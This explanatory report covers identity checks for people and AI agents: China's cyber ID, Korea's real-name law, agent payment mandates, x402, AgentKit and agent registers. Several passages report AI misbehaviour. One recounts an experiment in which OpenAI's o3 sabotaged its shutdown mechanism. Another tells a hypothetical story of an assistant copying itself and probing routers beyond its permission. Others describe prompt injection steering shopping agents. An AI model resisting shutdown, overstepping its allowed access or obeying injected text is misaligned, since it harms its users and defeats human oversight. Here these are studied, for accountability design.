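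China already required websites to verify users' real names, and its online identity service lets people verify theirs without giving each site their details. If somebody uses the service's code, a platform should not demand further identity information in plain text, according to Biometric Update. MLex's *China's new measures for online-identity authentication to take effect July 15* (2025) notes that the rules encourage people to enrol but do not require it. By May 2025, 6 million people, about 0.4% of the population, had activated an ID, and the app had handled 12.5 million authentications, or about two per person enrolled, according to Xinhua's *6 million cyberspace IDs granted in China* (2025). The service is for people, and China is building a separate identity layer for AI agents.

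### Why proof of identity does not show that someone is new

Suppose a discussion site requires everyone to prove that they are over 18. The five people with 1,000 accounts can each present their own licence 200 times. The site receives 1,000 genuine proofs and has no reason to think that only five people sent them. The licensing agency has one record for Ana, but the site receives only the fact that the account holder is over 18, which is also true of millions of other people.

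If Ana's phone always sent the same signed list, the site could notice the repetition. Any two sites that compared their records could also notice it and track her from one to the other. Issuers can prevent this by giving the phone a batch of single-use copies, each with a different key and new random numbers. This protects Ana's privacy, but it also removes the repeated value that would have exposed her second account.

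If the site gave up anonymity and compared names and licence numbers, it would catch most duplicates. It could still miss some people with two documents, such as a licence and a passport-based ID with different numbers. A French citizen living in Germany may also be able to get a wallet from each country. These gaps are small, since the five people would get only ten accounts even if each had two documents that the site could not match.

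China's rules go further towards uniqueness by defining the internet code as corresponding one-to-one with a person's identity information. A platform could in principle use the code to count people without learning their names. However, the government can link the code to the person, which a personhood credential is meant to prevent.

### What a state would have to add

To limit accounts without collecting names, a site needs a service-specific pseudonym, like the one a personhood credential gives its holder. Germany's electronic identity card can already produce something close to this by combining its own secret with the website's identifier. The result stays the same on every visit. But a replacement card has a new secret, so the limit is one account per card.

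The EU Regulation also requires wallets to let users generate pseudonyms, which protect people from having to give their names where no law requires it. But pseudonyms do not limit how many accounts a person can open on a site if the wallet can generate another pseudonym for that site.

A zero-knowledge proof could let a site use an ordinary government credential to limit how many accounts each person opens. Ana's phone would prove that it holds a valid signed credential and that it calculated a nullifier, the number a site uses to recognise a repeat enrolment, from a value in that credential. Choosing that value is difficult. If the phone used her national identity number, the state, or any employer or hospital that knew the number, could calculate her nullifier for any site and find her account there. If the phone used its own private key, nobody else could calculate her nullifier, but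 each new phone would give her a new one and let her open another account.

The value therefore has to stay the same when Ana changes phones, and the state must not learn it. A government could copy World's arrangement, in which several servers jointly hold a secret key, as long as independent bodies ran the servers and did not pool their shares of the key.

The issuer would also have to keep one record per person through changes of name, lost documents and moves between countries. It would need to cancel credentials when people die, without publishing a list that lets sites identify living holders. A corrupt official who added a fictitious person to the register would allow an extra account at every site that relied on it. States already try to prevent false and duplicate records, so they would not have to enrol everyone again, but they would have to build and pay for the rest of the system.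 A licensing agency gains little from limiting accounts on other organisations' websites.

### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea required identity checks on ordinary websites for five years. *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* (Lee, 2012) reports that the law had support from both main parties and followed a series of celebrity suicides that people blamed on malicious comments. According to the digital rights network APC, the law took effect in 2007 and first covered 37 major sites and some government ones. By 2012 it covered sites that averaged more than 100,000 visitors a day, according to Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012).

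Users typically entered their name and resident registration number, which Koreans normally kept for life, and the site checked that the two matched. They could still post under a nickname. The site had to store their identity information and give it to investigators on request, according to Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023).

The effect on abuse seems to have been small. Malicious comments fell from 13.9% of the total in 2007 to 13.0% a year later, according to figures attributed to the regulator, the Korea Communications Commission. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the law caused the fall or whether abuse would have grown without it. The Constitutional Court found no evidence that the law had achieved its aims, according to The Next Web's *South Korea scraps law requiring use of real names online* (2012).

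The requirement to store identity data also made large websites more attractive to thieves. In July 2011, attackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, two services run by SK Communications. South Korea had about 50 million people. Anyone who had a victim's name and registration number could try to pass the check as that person. BBC News' *South Korea's real-name net law is rejected by court* (2012) mentions complaints that the system had made identity theft easier.

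The court unanimously struck down the rule on 23 August 2012. According to Lee, the judges said it discouraged people from voicing dissent for fear of punishment. JURIST's *South Korea high court overturns real name requirement for posting online* (2012) reports that they also held that the rule violated privacy and was a prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before anyone has said anything unlawful.

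The court also cited users' move to overseas sites, which put Korean sites at a disadvantage. Facebook and Twitter were exempt from the rule, according to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* (2012). Open Net recalls that YouTube avoided it in 2009 by turning off uploads for users whose country setting was Korea.

The Korean system tested whether people behave better when the authorities can find them. It provides weaker evidence on whether a limit on accounts would stop five people from posing as 1,000. A phone-based credential would also fix one of the system's main weaknesses, because websites would never hold the private key and thieves could not steal it from them. It would do nothing about overseas sites, so a group that only wants an audience could follow its audience there. But a group that wants to flood a particular government consultation has to pass whatever check that consultation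 uses.

### Surveillance and exclusion

Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports warnings from digital rights groups that the EU wallet's safeguards are not ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track. The EU answers that users share only the facts a service needs, and RIA stresses that the wallet is voluntary. Selective disclosure limits what one site learns, but it does not stop sites from comparing signatures or keys that appear more than once. Preventing that depends on how well each country's wallet uses single-use copies of credentials or zero-knowledge proofs.

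In China, there is also concern that the state could exclude people. A critic quoted in NCHRD's *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns* (2025) says that authorities who revoke somebody's certificate can "effectively erase your entire online existence", whereas a ban from one platform used to leave the others open. The risk is greatest if sites stop accepting other ways to verify a name. Officials reply that a single credential reduces the personal information people have to share. This is a good answer to Korea's problem of identity data spread across many companies, but it does not address the critic's concern, because the government that issues the certificate can also withdraw it.

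Government credentials also leave out people who have no official documents and those who have documents but no suitable phone. The TSA accepts state digital IDs only if they are based on a licence or card that meets the federal REAL ID standard. The usual reply is that a smartphone is optional, as in Estonia, where RIA says people can go on using identity cards and Mobile-ID. This helps people without a smartphone, but those without documents would still need an issuer that accepts other evidence, such as vouching.

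Each alternative to the wallet also gives a small group another way to open extra accounts. If a site allows one account per wallet but lets people without a wallet sign up with a phone number, the group will buy phone numbers. The site can make the alternative as strict as the wallet, for instance by requiring an in-person visit, but then people without a wallet have to travel to sign up.

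## Know-your-agent checks in payments and shopping

A digital wallet can show facts about Ana while she is there to unlock her phone. If she sends an AI agent to buy shoes overnight, the shop deals only with the agent, and fraud systems may mistake it for a thief. Lev Brodsky, chief technology officer of the payments company FinteqHub, points out that a purchase at 3 a.m. from a cloud server, with none of the usual signs of a human at the website, looks suspicious but is routine for an agent (quoted in Daly, 2026, *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*). Blocking all such visitors would keep out bots but also turn away paying customers.

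Know-your-agent (KYA) checks are the payment industry's way of identifying AI agents and who is behind them. In *'Know your agent'*, Gordon (2026) quotes Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, summarizing the checks: "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?"

### Agent, principal and mandate

A full check tests three separate claims. The agent claim is that a particular, known piece of software sent the request. The principal claim is that this software acts for a particular person or organisation. The mandate claim is that the action falls within what the principal allowed. The mandate is a signed statement of what the agent may do, up to what amount and until when.

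Each claim can be true while another is false. Suppose Ana allows her agent to spend up to $200 on shoes this week. If the agent buys a $240 pair, the shop knows the agent and the principal, but the purchase exceeds the mandate. If a thief who knows Ana's passcode approves the mandate on her phone, the agent is genuine and follows its instructions, but the principal isn't Ana. If another program copies Ana's mandate and presents it, the principal and the mandate are genuine, but the agent isn't the one Ana authorized.

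An agent's claim about whom it acts for is harder to test when that principal is a company. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, warns that if the chain of authority starts with a shell company, the agent's credential is properly signed but identifies no real person.

A purchase can go wrong even when all three claims are true. Hidden text on a web page may cause the agent to choose a poor pair at $199, an attack called prompt injection. AP2 is a system that Google launched, and according to its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the designers assume that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection and treat every agent as a potential attacker. A mandate limits how much Ana can lose, but it does not make the agent choose well.

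### One pair of shoes, from permission to receipt

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) on 16 September 2025. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay Acceptance Framework followed in October. AP2 specifies mandates in detail, while the card networks specify how an agent identifies itself to a shop's website. Suppose Ana's purchase uses both AP2 and a card network's system.

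On Monday the agent drafts a mandate but cannot approve it. AP2 requires a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code instead of a language model, to show Ana the terms. She approves them with her face or fingerprint, and her phone signs two documents with her private key.

The Checkout Mandate goes to the shop and covers what the agent may buy and where. The Payment Mandate goes to the companies that handle the payment and covers how much the agent may spend. Ana's Payment Mandate sets a maximum of 20,000 cents, lists the shops the agent may pay and gives the start and end dates for payments. Both documents contain the agent's public key, so another program that copies them cannot use them without the agent's private key.

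Software can check a price more easily than it can check the word "shoes". AP2's standard limit on goods is a list of product identifiers, so the agent has to find suitable pairs before Ana signs. If her request is less specific, the shop can require her to come back and confirm the purchase. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) sets out a related format for recording users' instructions. Software enforces the format's limits on amount, payee and merchant, but brand, colour and size are recorded only for information. An agent that bought the wrong size for $199 could therefore pass these checks.

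AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that leaves the agent enough time, and its sample mandate lasts one hour. Verifiable Intent allows expiry times between 24 hours and 30 days when an agent buys on its own, so Ana's week would fit.

The agent then visits a shop's website and attaches a signature to its request:

*σ* = Sign(*k*, *site*, *page*, *start*, *end*, *nonce*, *purpose*)

Here *k* is the agent's private key. The signature is valid from *start* to *end*, *nonce* is a value that the agent uses only once, and *purpose* shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. The request also identifies the agent's public key, which Visa or Mastercard lists in a directory of registered agents.

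Many shops will leave the check to a company that handles their web traffic, such as Cloudflare. According to Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce*, Cloudflare looks up the public key, confirms that the signature has not expired, rejects any nonce it has recently seen, reads the purpose and verifies the signature. A thief who copied the request could not reuse it at the same shop, because the nonce would repeat, or at another shop, because the signature covers the site. If Ana consents, the agent can also pass on her loyalty number, her email address or a reference to her card account, according to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025).

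The shop now knows which agent is visiting. It has not yet checked the $200 limit, because the web signature does not contain it.

The agent picks a pair for $199, and the shop signs the cart to confirm the goods and the price. The agent then signs a completed version of each mandate. Both versions contain a hash of the signed cart, so neither works with a different cart. The card network receives the hash but does not need the list of goods.

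The agent sends the original and completed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, the company that supplies Ana's card details for the purchase. The credential provider may also share them with the card network. These companies verify that Ana's phone signed the limits, that the authorised agent signed the payment, that the shop is on the list and that the price of 19,900 cents is within the 20,000-cent limit. If every check passes, the credential provider issues a payment token for this purchase. If delivery added $5, the total would be 20,400 cents and the provider would refuse, but Ana could still approve the new price herself.

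The agent gives the token to the shop, which compares the cart with the Checkout Mandate and submits the payment. The card network passes the payment to Ana's bank, which checks for fraud and available funds as usual. The bank can learn that an agent is involved, and it can decline the payment or ask Ana to confirm it even if the mandate is valid.

A faulty agent could exceed the $200 limit by buying a $199 pair at one shop and then using the same mandate at another. AP2 forbids this, but it relies mainly on the agent's own software to wait for a signed rejection before trying again. The credential provider and the network may refuse overlapping mandates, but they do not have to. Since the agent is a potential attacker, Ana's limit is secure only if one of these payment companies tracks the mandate's use. For repeat purchases, AP2 has a separate budget rule that requires a running total.

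After the sale, the shop and its payment processor return signed receipts. If Ana disputes the charge, an investigator can recompute the hash of the cart and confirm that the mandates and receipts all refer to it. Together, these records show what Ana allowed, what the agent chose and what each company accepted. If the agent had paid $240, they would show that the payment companies approved something outside the mandate. A $199 purchase from the list would be within the mandate, even if Ana disliked the pair the agent chose.

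The record does not settle who bears the loss. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* and Verifiable Intent both leave dispute procedures out of scope. Both provide evidence that the card networks can use when they set liability rules.

The signatures in this purchase rely on the curves that Valsorda suspects are weak. Cloudflare's example uses Ed25519, which relies on Curve25519, and AP2's examples use P-256. Someone who recovered Ana's private key could sign mandates of any size in her name. The damage would be easier to contain than damage from forged personhood credentials, because her bank knows whose account it is, can block the card and can often reverse the payment.

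### How the three systems differ

| | Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Mastercard Agent Pay | Google's AP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Lets a shop recognise an approved agent and its customer | Registers agents and gives them payment tokens | Ties a payment to instructions the user approved |
| Who approves the agent | Visa | Mastercard | No single body |
| Where the spending limit is | Outside the signed web request | In separate data about the purchase, including Verifiable Intent | In the Payment Mandate |
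| Kind of payment | Visa cards at launch | Mastercard cards | Cards first, with a design open to other methods |

Visa and Mastercard have tried to spare shops extra work. In *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*, Mastercard's chief digital officer, Fourez (2025), explains that the company registers and verifies each agent before letting it pay over the network. The agent can then enter a token in the ordinary card fields of a checkout page, so the shop needs no new code. AP2 means more work for shops, which have to sign carts and check mandates or hire someone to do it.

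AP2 lets the companies that verify a mandate rely either on the user's credential or on a list of agent suppliers they trust. If they rely on the list, the supplier signs in Ana's place, and the evidence that she agreed is only as reliable as the supplier. In a dispute between Ana and the supplier, that evidence would be much weaker than a signature from her own phone.

Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard introduced with Google in March 2026, brings the two approaches closer together. It links three signatures. The credential provider vouches for Ana's phone for about a year, her phone authorises the agent for up to 30 days, and the agent signs a final purchase valid for about five minutes. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026) wrote that Mastercard would build it into Agent Pay in the coming months.

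Birch welcomes the card networks' systems but objects that they show only that a network has registered the agent. On their own, they do not give a shop legally recognised proof of who the principal is and what that principal authorised. He hopes Europe's identity infrastructure will supply that proof, but most of the EU's digital identity wallets are running late.

### Why adaptive agents fit payment rules badly

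*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (April 2026), an International Monetary Fund note by Sonja Davidovic and Hervé Tourpe, identifies a mismatch between payment systems and AI agents that recognising the agents does not remove. Payment systems depend on predictable rules, and everyone involved needs to know when a payment is final and who is accountable for it. But an agent can respond to the same prompt in different ways. If Ana gives hers the same instruction on two Mondays, it may buy different shoes from different shops. This flexibility makes the agent useful, but it also means her bank cannot know in advance what a correct payment will look like.

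Davidovic and Tourpe divide a payment into intent, authorization and settlement layers. According to Channel Africa, they would let agents work in the intent layer, where somebody decides what to buy. They warn that letting agents start irreversible payments without safeguards could lead to errors, fraud and disputes over liability.

AP2 makes nearly the same distinction. The agent may choose the shoes, but ordinary code has to verify the mandate. This works well for limits that software can express as numbers or lists. The code cannot check whether the shoes are comfortable, so the mismatch remains wherever Ana's wishes are vaguer than her mandate.

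The IMF also warns about correlated behaviour, where many agents react to the same event in the same way. Mandate checks apply to each principal's purchases separately. A thousand agents, each with its own mandate, could spend $200 each on the same product within a minute and pass every check, even though their purchases would total $200,000 and might use up the shop's stock.

Vetting an agent once also does not guarantee how it will behave later. PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar — and Safe* quotes Rubail Birwadker, a senior Visa executive, who wants "some form of continuous validation of agent behavior". A signature cannot provide this, because a developer can replace the model behind an agent and keep the same key.

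### x402: payment without identity

Agents can also pay without any of these identity checks. x402, a protocol from Cloudflare and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, lets software pay for each request it makes. Suppose an agent requests a weather forecast from a server. The server replies with web status code 402, "Payment Required", along with a price and an address. The agent signs a transfer, typically in a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar), and repeats the request with the payment attached. The server confirms the payment and sends the forecast. The agent needs only the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, and software can generate a new key almost instantly.

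An x402 price limits how much a group can do, but not how many participants it can pose as. At one cent per request, 100,000 requests cost $1,000, whether one agent sends them all or 1,000 agents send 100 each. Charging per request may be enough for a weather service that only needs to cover its costs. But five people with 1,000 wallets could still exploit a service that gave each wallet a vote or a free sample.

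The payment also does not show that a principal allowed it. If a web page tricks the agent into paying a fraudster, no card issuer can reverse the transfer, so x402 can produce the irreversible payments that worry Davidovic and Tourpe.

x402 doesn't require an identity, but developers can combine it with systems that supply one. AP2 includes a sample purchase that uses x402 for payment. Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* reports that Visa was working with Coinbase on compatibility.

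### AgentKit: many agents, one human

World released AgentKit in March 2026 to let systems like x402 count the people behind agents. *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* (Snow, 2026) explains that someone who has verified their World ID with an iris scan can register one or more agents under it. Each agent can then prove to compatible websites that a unique human is behind it, without revealing who.

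If five people register 200 agents each, a site can count five humans instead of 1,000 visitors. It could, for example, give each person three free searches a day, no matter how many agents they use. Snow describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where 1.6 million agents registered within days of its launch and even the platform could not reliably tell how many people were behind them.

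AgentKit tests only part of the principal claim. The site learns that a unique human is behind the agent, but not whom to sue. The proof of humanity also doesn't show the agent's spending limit, so the agent could be paying far more than its owner intended. A card payment is better on both points, because the bank knows the account holder and can check a mandate. But one person can hold several cards, so card accounts are a poor way to count people.

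Some sites may want evidence of both payment and identity. In The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*, x402 founder Erik Reppel calls payments the "how" of agentic commerce and identity the "who". The first release of AgentKit was a beta for developers who already had a verified World ID.

### Tests and early use in 2026

Agents were already shopping on a large scale by autumn 2026. Birch, citing Meta, reports that 10 million people in the United States downloaded Meta's Muse agent in 40 days, that shopping was its most common use, and that purchases averaged more than $200. The figures don't include how many of these purchases went through a know-your-agent check.

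Visa announced in July that agents were making live purchases in Europe, with more than 30 card issuers and merchants taking part. Mastercard says all its European issuers can now handle Agent Pay, which measures readiness more than use. Birch also mentions that Danske Bank and Mastercard completed Denmark's first payment by an AI agent acting entirely on its own.

PYMNTS's *Hong Kong Tests 'Know Your Agent' Controls in Payment Workflows* (2026) reported on 27 August that Hong Kong was just starting to test how financial institutions might identify the agents acting for their customers.

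On 10 September, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa said they had begun work on a common know-your-agent framework, according to Reuters. Each had its own protocol, so one network might not recognize an agent that another did. The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks* reports that the work will run through BuildFin.ai, a platform that Singapore's central bank convened, and that the companies will explore common principles. Each will keep its own approval process. If one network rejects a group's agent, the group could therefore still apply to the others, unless the networks share their reasons for rejecting it.

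Daly described two pilots on 20 November. In one, from Visa and the financial software companies BILL and Billtrust, an agent pays a supplier's invoice after the buyer approves it. Billtrust authenticates the agent with Visa's protocol, and BILL then completes the payment.

The other pilot gave the agent more freedom. Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, worked with Hyundai Card, a South Korean card company. Hyundai Card's agent managed euros in a Frankfurt account and could request currency trades. Kinexys verified the agent and compared each request with a mandate that Hyundai Card had signed. Kinexys's own agent could then execute the trade, refer it to a human or refuse it.

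Both pilots involved companies that had agreed to work together, so nobody had to establish who a stranger's agent was working for. The pilots show that cooperative companies can connect agents to payment systems, but they provide little evidence of how well the checks would work against a group determined to deceive. Kinexys has so far tested one agent dealing with one other agent, and plans to test one dealing with many. Daly judges that both projects are far from letting agents choose suppliers, negotiate terms and pay on their own.

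### Whom the checks protect

The payment companies designed these checks mainly to prevent fraud and provide evidence about who is liable. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* presents the protocol as a way to authenticate AI-driven requests and prevent fraud. PYMNTS's *The KYA Moment* adds the commercial reason that banks that can recognise legitimate agents will approve more payments and wrongly decline fewer. Mastercard lists risks to the user, the merchant, the payment network, the credential provider and the agent platform, but not to people outside the transaction, whom a principal might use an agent to harm.

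This focus limits how far the checks can restrain small groups. Ana's mandate protects her from her agent. But if the principal is a group of five people running a deceptive campaign, they can write a mandate that authorises $50,000 of advertising, and the checks will confirm that the agent is buying what they want. The advertising company may object to the campaign, but it would have to detect the deception some other way.

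Registering agents does not close this gap, because the group can use a popular agent that the card networks have already approved. Visa's *Security and Trust* says the company vets "trusted AI partners", meaning the suppliers of agents, not everyone who uses them. Approval could even help the group. Lohe and Allen describe a planned Cloudflare setting that would let agents registered with Visa or Mastercard past a site's other bot defences. If a site switched it on, the group's agent would bypass those defences just as an honest customer's would.

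The checks are more useful against a group that wants to spend other people's money. Along with a stolen card number, the group would need a mandate that appeared to come from the cardholder. But this helps only if the shop or bank requires the mandate. If an ordinary checkout page still accepts the card number alone, the group can have its agent pose as a human shopper.

Sellers can also use the checks to limit how much one principal buys. Suppose a ticket seller allows four tickets per customer. If it counts email addresses, five people with 1,000 addresses can buy 4,000 tickets. If it counts card accounts, they need 1,000 cards to do the same. If it uses a tool like AgentKit to count humans, they can buy only 20 unless they recruit other people. Visa's protocol can carry email addresses and card-account references, but only with the customer's consent, so the seller would have to turn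 away agents that withheld them.

Payment records may help investigators find the account behind a harmful purchase, but investigators would still need legal registers to connect a company's account to the people who control it. Payment companies have a clear reason to keep records that help them resolve disputes, but less reason to refuse a group that pays its bills and generates no chargebacks. Governments that want these checks to restrain such groups would probably have to require payment companies by law to refuse them, as they required banks to look for money laundering.

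## Registering agents and tracing them to a responsible person

An agent that buys nothing leaves no payment records for investigators to follow. When it posts comments, sends emails or probes a server, investigators can trace it only if somebody has recorded who runs it. Legal scholars and engineers have proposed registers to hold such records, and China has built a national system for this purpose.

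### From an action to an agent, and from the agent to a person

If an agent talks a retired teacher into sending $5,000 to a fraudster and she wants to sue, she has to show which agent sent the messages and which person or organisation ran it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes tracing as two links, from the action to the agent and from the agent to its principal, which a legal proceeding has to join.

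Linking an action to an agent depends on evidence created when the agent acts, such as a signature made with its private key. If the messages were unsigned, even a perfect register of agents would not help, because nobody would know which entry to look up. The register is needed to link the agent to its principal. If signatures prove that agent 4417 wrote the messages but nobody recorded who runs it, the teacher still does not know whom to sue.

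The chance of a successful trace is therefore

P(*traced*) = P(*agent identified*) × P(*principal identified*, given the agent)

If the two chances were 90% and 80%, 72% of traces would succeed. The success rate would be lower for a group that wants to stay hidden, because it has to break only one link and can choose the easier one.

When a company runs an agent on its own website, it is easy to link an action to the agent and the agent to a responsible person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. An agent that a stranger runs from a rented server provides neither link. Some companies have begun to supply the link from action to agent. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, signs the web requests it sends so that a website can tell it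 from an impostor, but the website would still have to ask OpenAI which customer sent it.

He and colleagues argue that nothing can replace tracing an agent to a responsible person when its actions have legal consequences. Logs can show exactly what an anonymous agent did without identifying a defendant. A bad reputation does not compensate a victim, and no safeguard prevents every harm. The argument is good for compensation and punishment but weaker for prevention, because a tool that blocks a fraudulent message protects the teacher whether or not anyone can name the sender.

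Finding the principal does not guarantee that a victim gets her money back. The principal may be abroad, have no money, or be a straw principal, a real person whose identity fronts for someone else. Courts would also have to decide whether the principal is at fault. Blycha and colleagues say it is an open question whether the law should hold people strictly liable for their agents, which would make them pay even if they had taken reasonable care.

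### What counts as one agent

A register of agents needs a rule for what counts as one agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A user lets an AI assistant speed up her internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends small open-source agents to probe nearby routers. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because her home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

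Arbel and colleagues distinguish between thin identity, which ties an AI's actions to a human principal, and thick identity, which picks out the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals. Thick identity is meant to let the law penalize the agent directly, for example by taking its funds.

Thick identity is much harder to establish. The assistant and its copies could count as one agent or eighteen. Models from several companies may work towards one goal, and two copies of the same model may work towards different goals. An agent can also receive new weights, instructions and memories until nothing remains of what its owner registered. If somebody copies an agent halfway through a task, either version could equally be called the original. Researchers cannot read an agent's goals from its weights to settle these questions, and its behaviour may mislead them.

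Penalties can be useless if the law miscounts the agents involved. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and suppose that Anna always gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If both twins care only that one of them succeeds, Anna will willingly take the punishment for Betty, and the law has to treat them as a single agent.

Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research as evidence that this matters for AI. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs, and resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine". Adding that the computer held the model's only copy increased resistance in every model that had already shown some. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models' behaviour depends on what happens to their copies. That is possible, but small changes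 in wording affect language models in many ways, so the experiment is weak evidence about where one agent ends and another begins.

They want thick identity because people cannot foresee or supervise everything their agents do. If the law could punish Walmart but never a violent employee, it would miss the person best placed to prevent the violence. They attribute to the legal scholar Jack Balkin the opposing view that the law only has to divide rights and duties among humans.

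Thin identity is enough to limit a small group that knows what its agents are doing. If five people run 1,000 agents, a website can apply its limit to the five people without knowing whether the agents are one or many. A limit on the number of agents per person would be easier to evade, because the group could register one agent and let it make copies.

### Registering instances, permissions or companies

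*IDs for AI Systems*, a 2024 paper by Alan Chan and co-authors, proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. People dealing with that instance could check, for example, whether the system has a safety certificate, and investigators would know whom to contact after an accident. Because each instance has its own identifier, nobody has to decide whether two copies are the same agent. But the identifier may lead only to the company that deployed the system, which would then have to know who its customer was.

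*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and co-authors, 2025) focuses on the permission a person gives an agent. It extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "log in with Google" buttons. Ana's agent would log in with its own credential, rather than as Ana, and carry proof that she had delegated certain powers to it. If it passed part of the task to another agent, the record would show that too. But the record might not identify the responsible person if the delegation began with an email account under a false name, just as a mandate from a shell company might not.

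Guidance for companies that run agents now combines identifiers and delegation in a principle called traceable identity. Each agent should have a unique identifier and credentials that expire, cover only certain actions and cannot be passed to another agent. Developers should announce major changes to a model, such as fine-tuning, so that someone can recheck the agent. Cloud providers can tie a credential to the machine that runs the agent, which stops a thief from using it elsewhere. These measures work well for a company that wants to keep track of its own agents, but they do not make an outsider reveal who is behind an agent.

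Some legal scholars, including Kolt, have proposed borrowing from business registration to register agents. Werbach has proposed tiered registration. A household's shopping agent could then face less scrutiny than a trading agent, but someone would have to check that principals had not registered a risky agent in a tier with light requirements.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be a party to lawsuits. Its owners would have to disclose their names, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was on the public record. By contrast, many US states let people form a limited liability company without disclosing its owners, so tracing an agent through a register that accepted any company as a principal could yield only a name and a mailing address.

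An A-corp would act through cryptographic keys. The AI that manages it would hold a master key and could issue narrower tokens to other AIs. One copy might be allowed to inspect network settings, and another to spend up to $100. A bank would check the token without needing to know whether the two copies were the same agent. Every signed action would be traceable to the A-corp and from there to its owners, even if the agent that took it no longer existed.

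The proposal also relies on incentives to establish thick identity. AIs need money and computing power to pursue any goal, so those in charge of an A-corp would have reason to give power only to others that share their goals. A-corps that chose badly would lose their resources and disappear. Over time, each surviving A-corp would behave like one agent with coherent goals, and fines would influence it. This is a prediction about a market that does not exist yet, and it assumes that the A-corps that choose badly fail before they do much damage.

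Limited liability is a more immediate difficulty. The owners would normally lose only what they had put in, so a group planning a fraud could put in very little and withdraw the proceeds quickly. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already pursue owners who use a company for fraud or leave it without enough money. They would also accept making owners fully liable if experience shows this is necessary. Either remedy would work against the five people only if the register had their real names.

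Blycha and colleagues go further and propose attaching legal rules to each registered agent in a form that software can check while the agent acts. Each agent would be tied to an identified person, who could revoke its authority. They also argue that organisations should admit only registered agents. If enough important services did this, registration could be worthwhile even without a law against unregistered agents, but a small group could still use services that admitted any agent.

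### China's national agent-identity layer

The Chinese system that He and colleagues describe links agents to verified people without telling websites who those people are. The Ministry of Public Security, which also runs China's identity service for people, holds the person's identity. The State Information Center, a public institution under the national planning agency, holds the link to the agent. The China Internet Network Information Center, which manages the .cn domain, gives each agent an address similar to an email address but does not know whom the agent belongs to.

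Suppose Wei wants to register an agent that runs on her computer. The State Information Center's app sends her to the ministry's service, which checks her identity, partly with a face scan. The ministry returns a reference number instead of her name. The number is specific to the app, so other organisations cannot use it to match their records.

Wei then installs a connector, software that the State Information Center supplies. Her agent generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The State Information Center records the public key alongside her reference number and issues a credential certifying that the agent belongs to a verified principal. If she registers another agent, she repeats this step but not the face scan. A company can register agents too, after a check against the national database of organisations.

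When the agent contacts a service that requires accountability, it uses the credential to create a new proof. The service learns that a verified principal is behind the agent, but not who that is, and keeps the proof as evidence. The agent can also sign its messages, which strengthens the evidence linking an action to that agent.

A trace takes two steps:

*r* = *L*(*agent*), then *person* = *I*(*r*)

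The State Information Center's table, *L*, lists the reference number *r* for each agent. The ministry's table, *I*, lists the person for each reference number. A legal authority first compels the Center to hand over *r*, then compels the ministry to look up the name. The Center never learns the name, and the ministry never learns which agent the inquiry is about. A thief would need both tables to identify Wei.

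### What the Chinese system leaves open

The barrier between the tables is institutional, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Both agencies belong to the same state, and no cryptography prevents an authority that can compel both from combining their records, for one agent or for all. Policy and law are supposed to prevent improper requests, but the software would not block them. Nobody notifies the person being traced. Each agency can log its own step, but nobody can currently combine the two logs to check for abuse without also learning who was behind the agents.

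Registration is voluntary under current law, so unregistered agents can still operate, although more people will feel pressure to register if more services demand proof. The system also cannot trace harm that leaves no signature or proof. Sub-agents that share their parent's connector use its keys, so a signature shows which family of agents acted but not which member. That is usually enough to find the principal, but not knowing which agent acted makes it harder to work out what went wrong.

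This system's proof, like a proof of age from a mobile licence, would not stop five people from posing as 1,000 on a website, because each could register 200 agents after a single face scan. If the website banned one agent, the group could register another. World's AgentKit lets a site count the humans behind agents but, unlike this system, gives investigators no name.

The State Information Center can see how many agents each principal has, because a principal's agents all share a reference number. It can also cut them all off without knowing the principal's name, and services that check proofs would then reject the agents' next requests. He and colleagues call this a "pseudonymous kill switch". It could restrain a group much more effectively than bans by individual websites. But the Center is supposed to use it only when an authorised government agency formally requests it. The rules do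 not yet specify which agencies qualify or how somebody could appeal.

These admissions make the July 2026 paper more credible, but insiders wrote it. One author runs Red Date Technology, which helped develop the system and owns shares in the venture that operates it. His co-authors work for state bodies involved in the project. Outsiders cannot reproduce or inspect the system, and the paper contains no measurements from public use.

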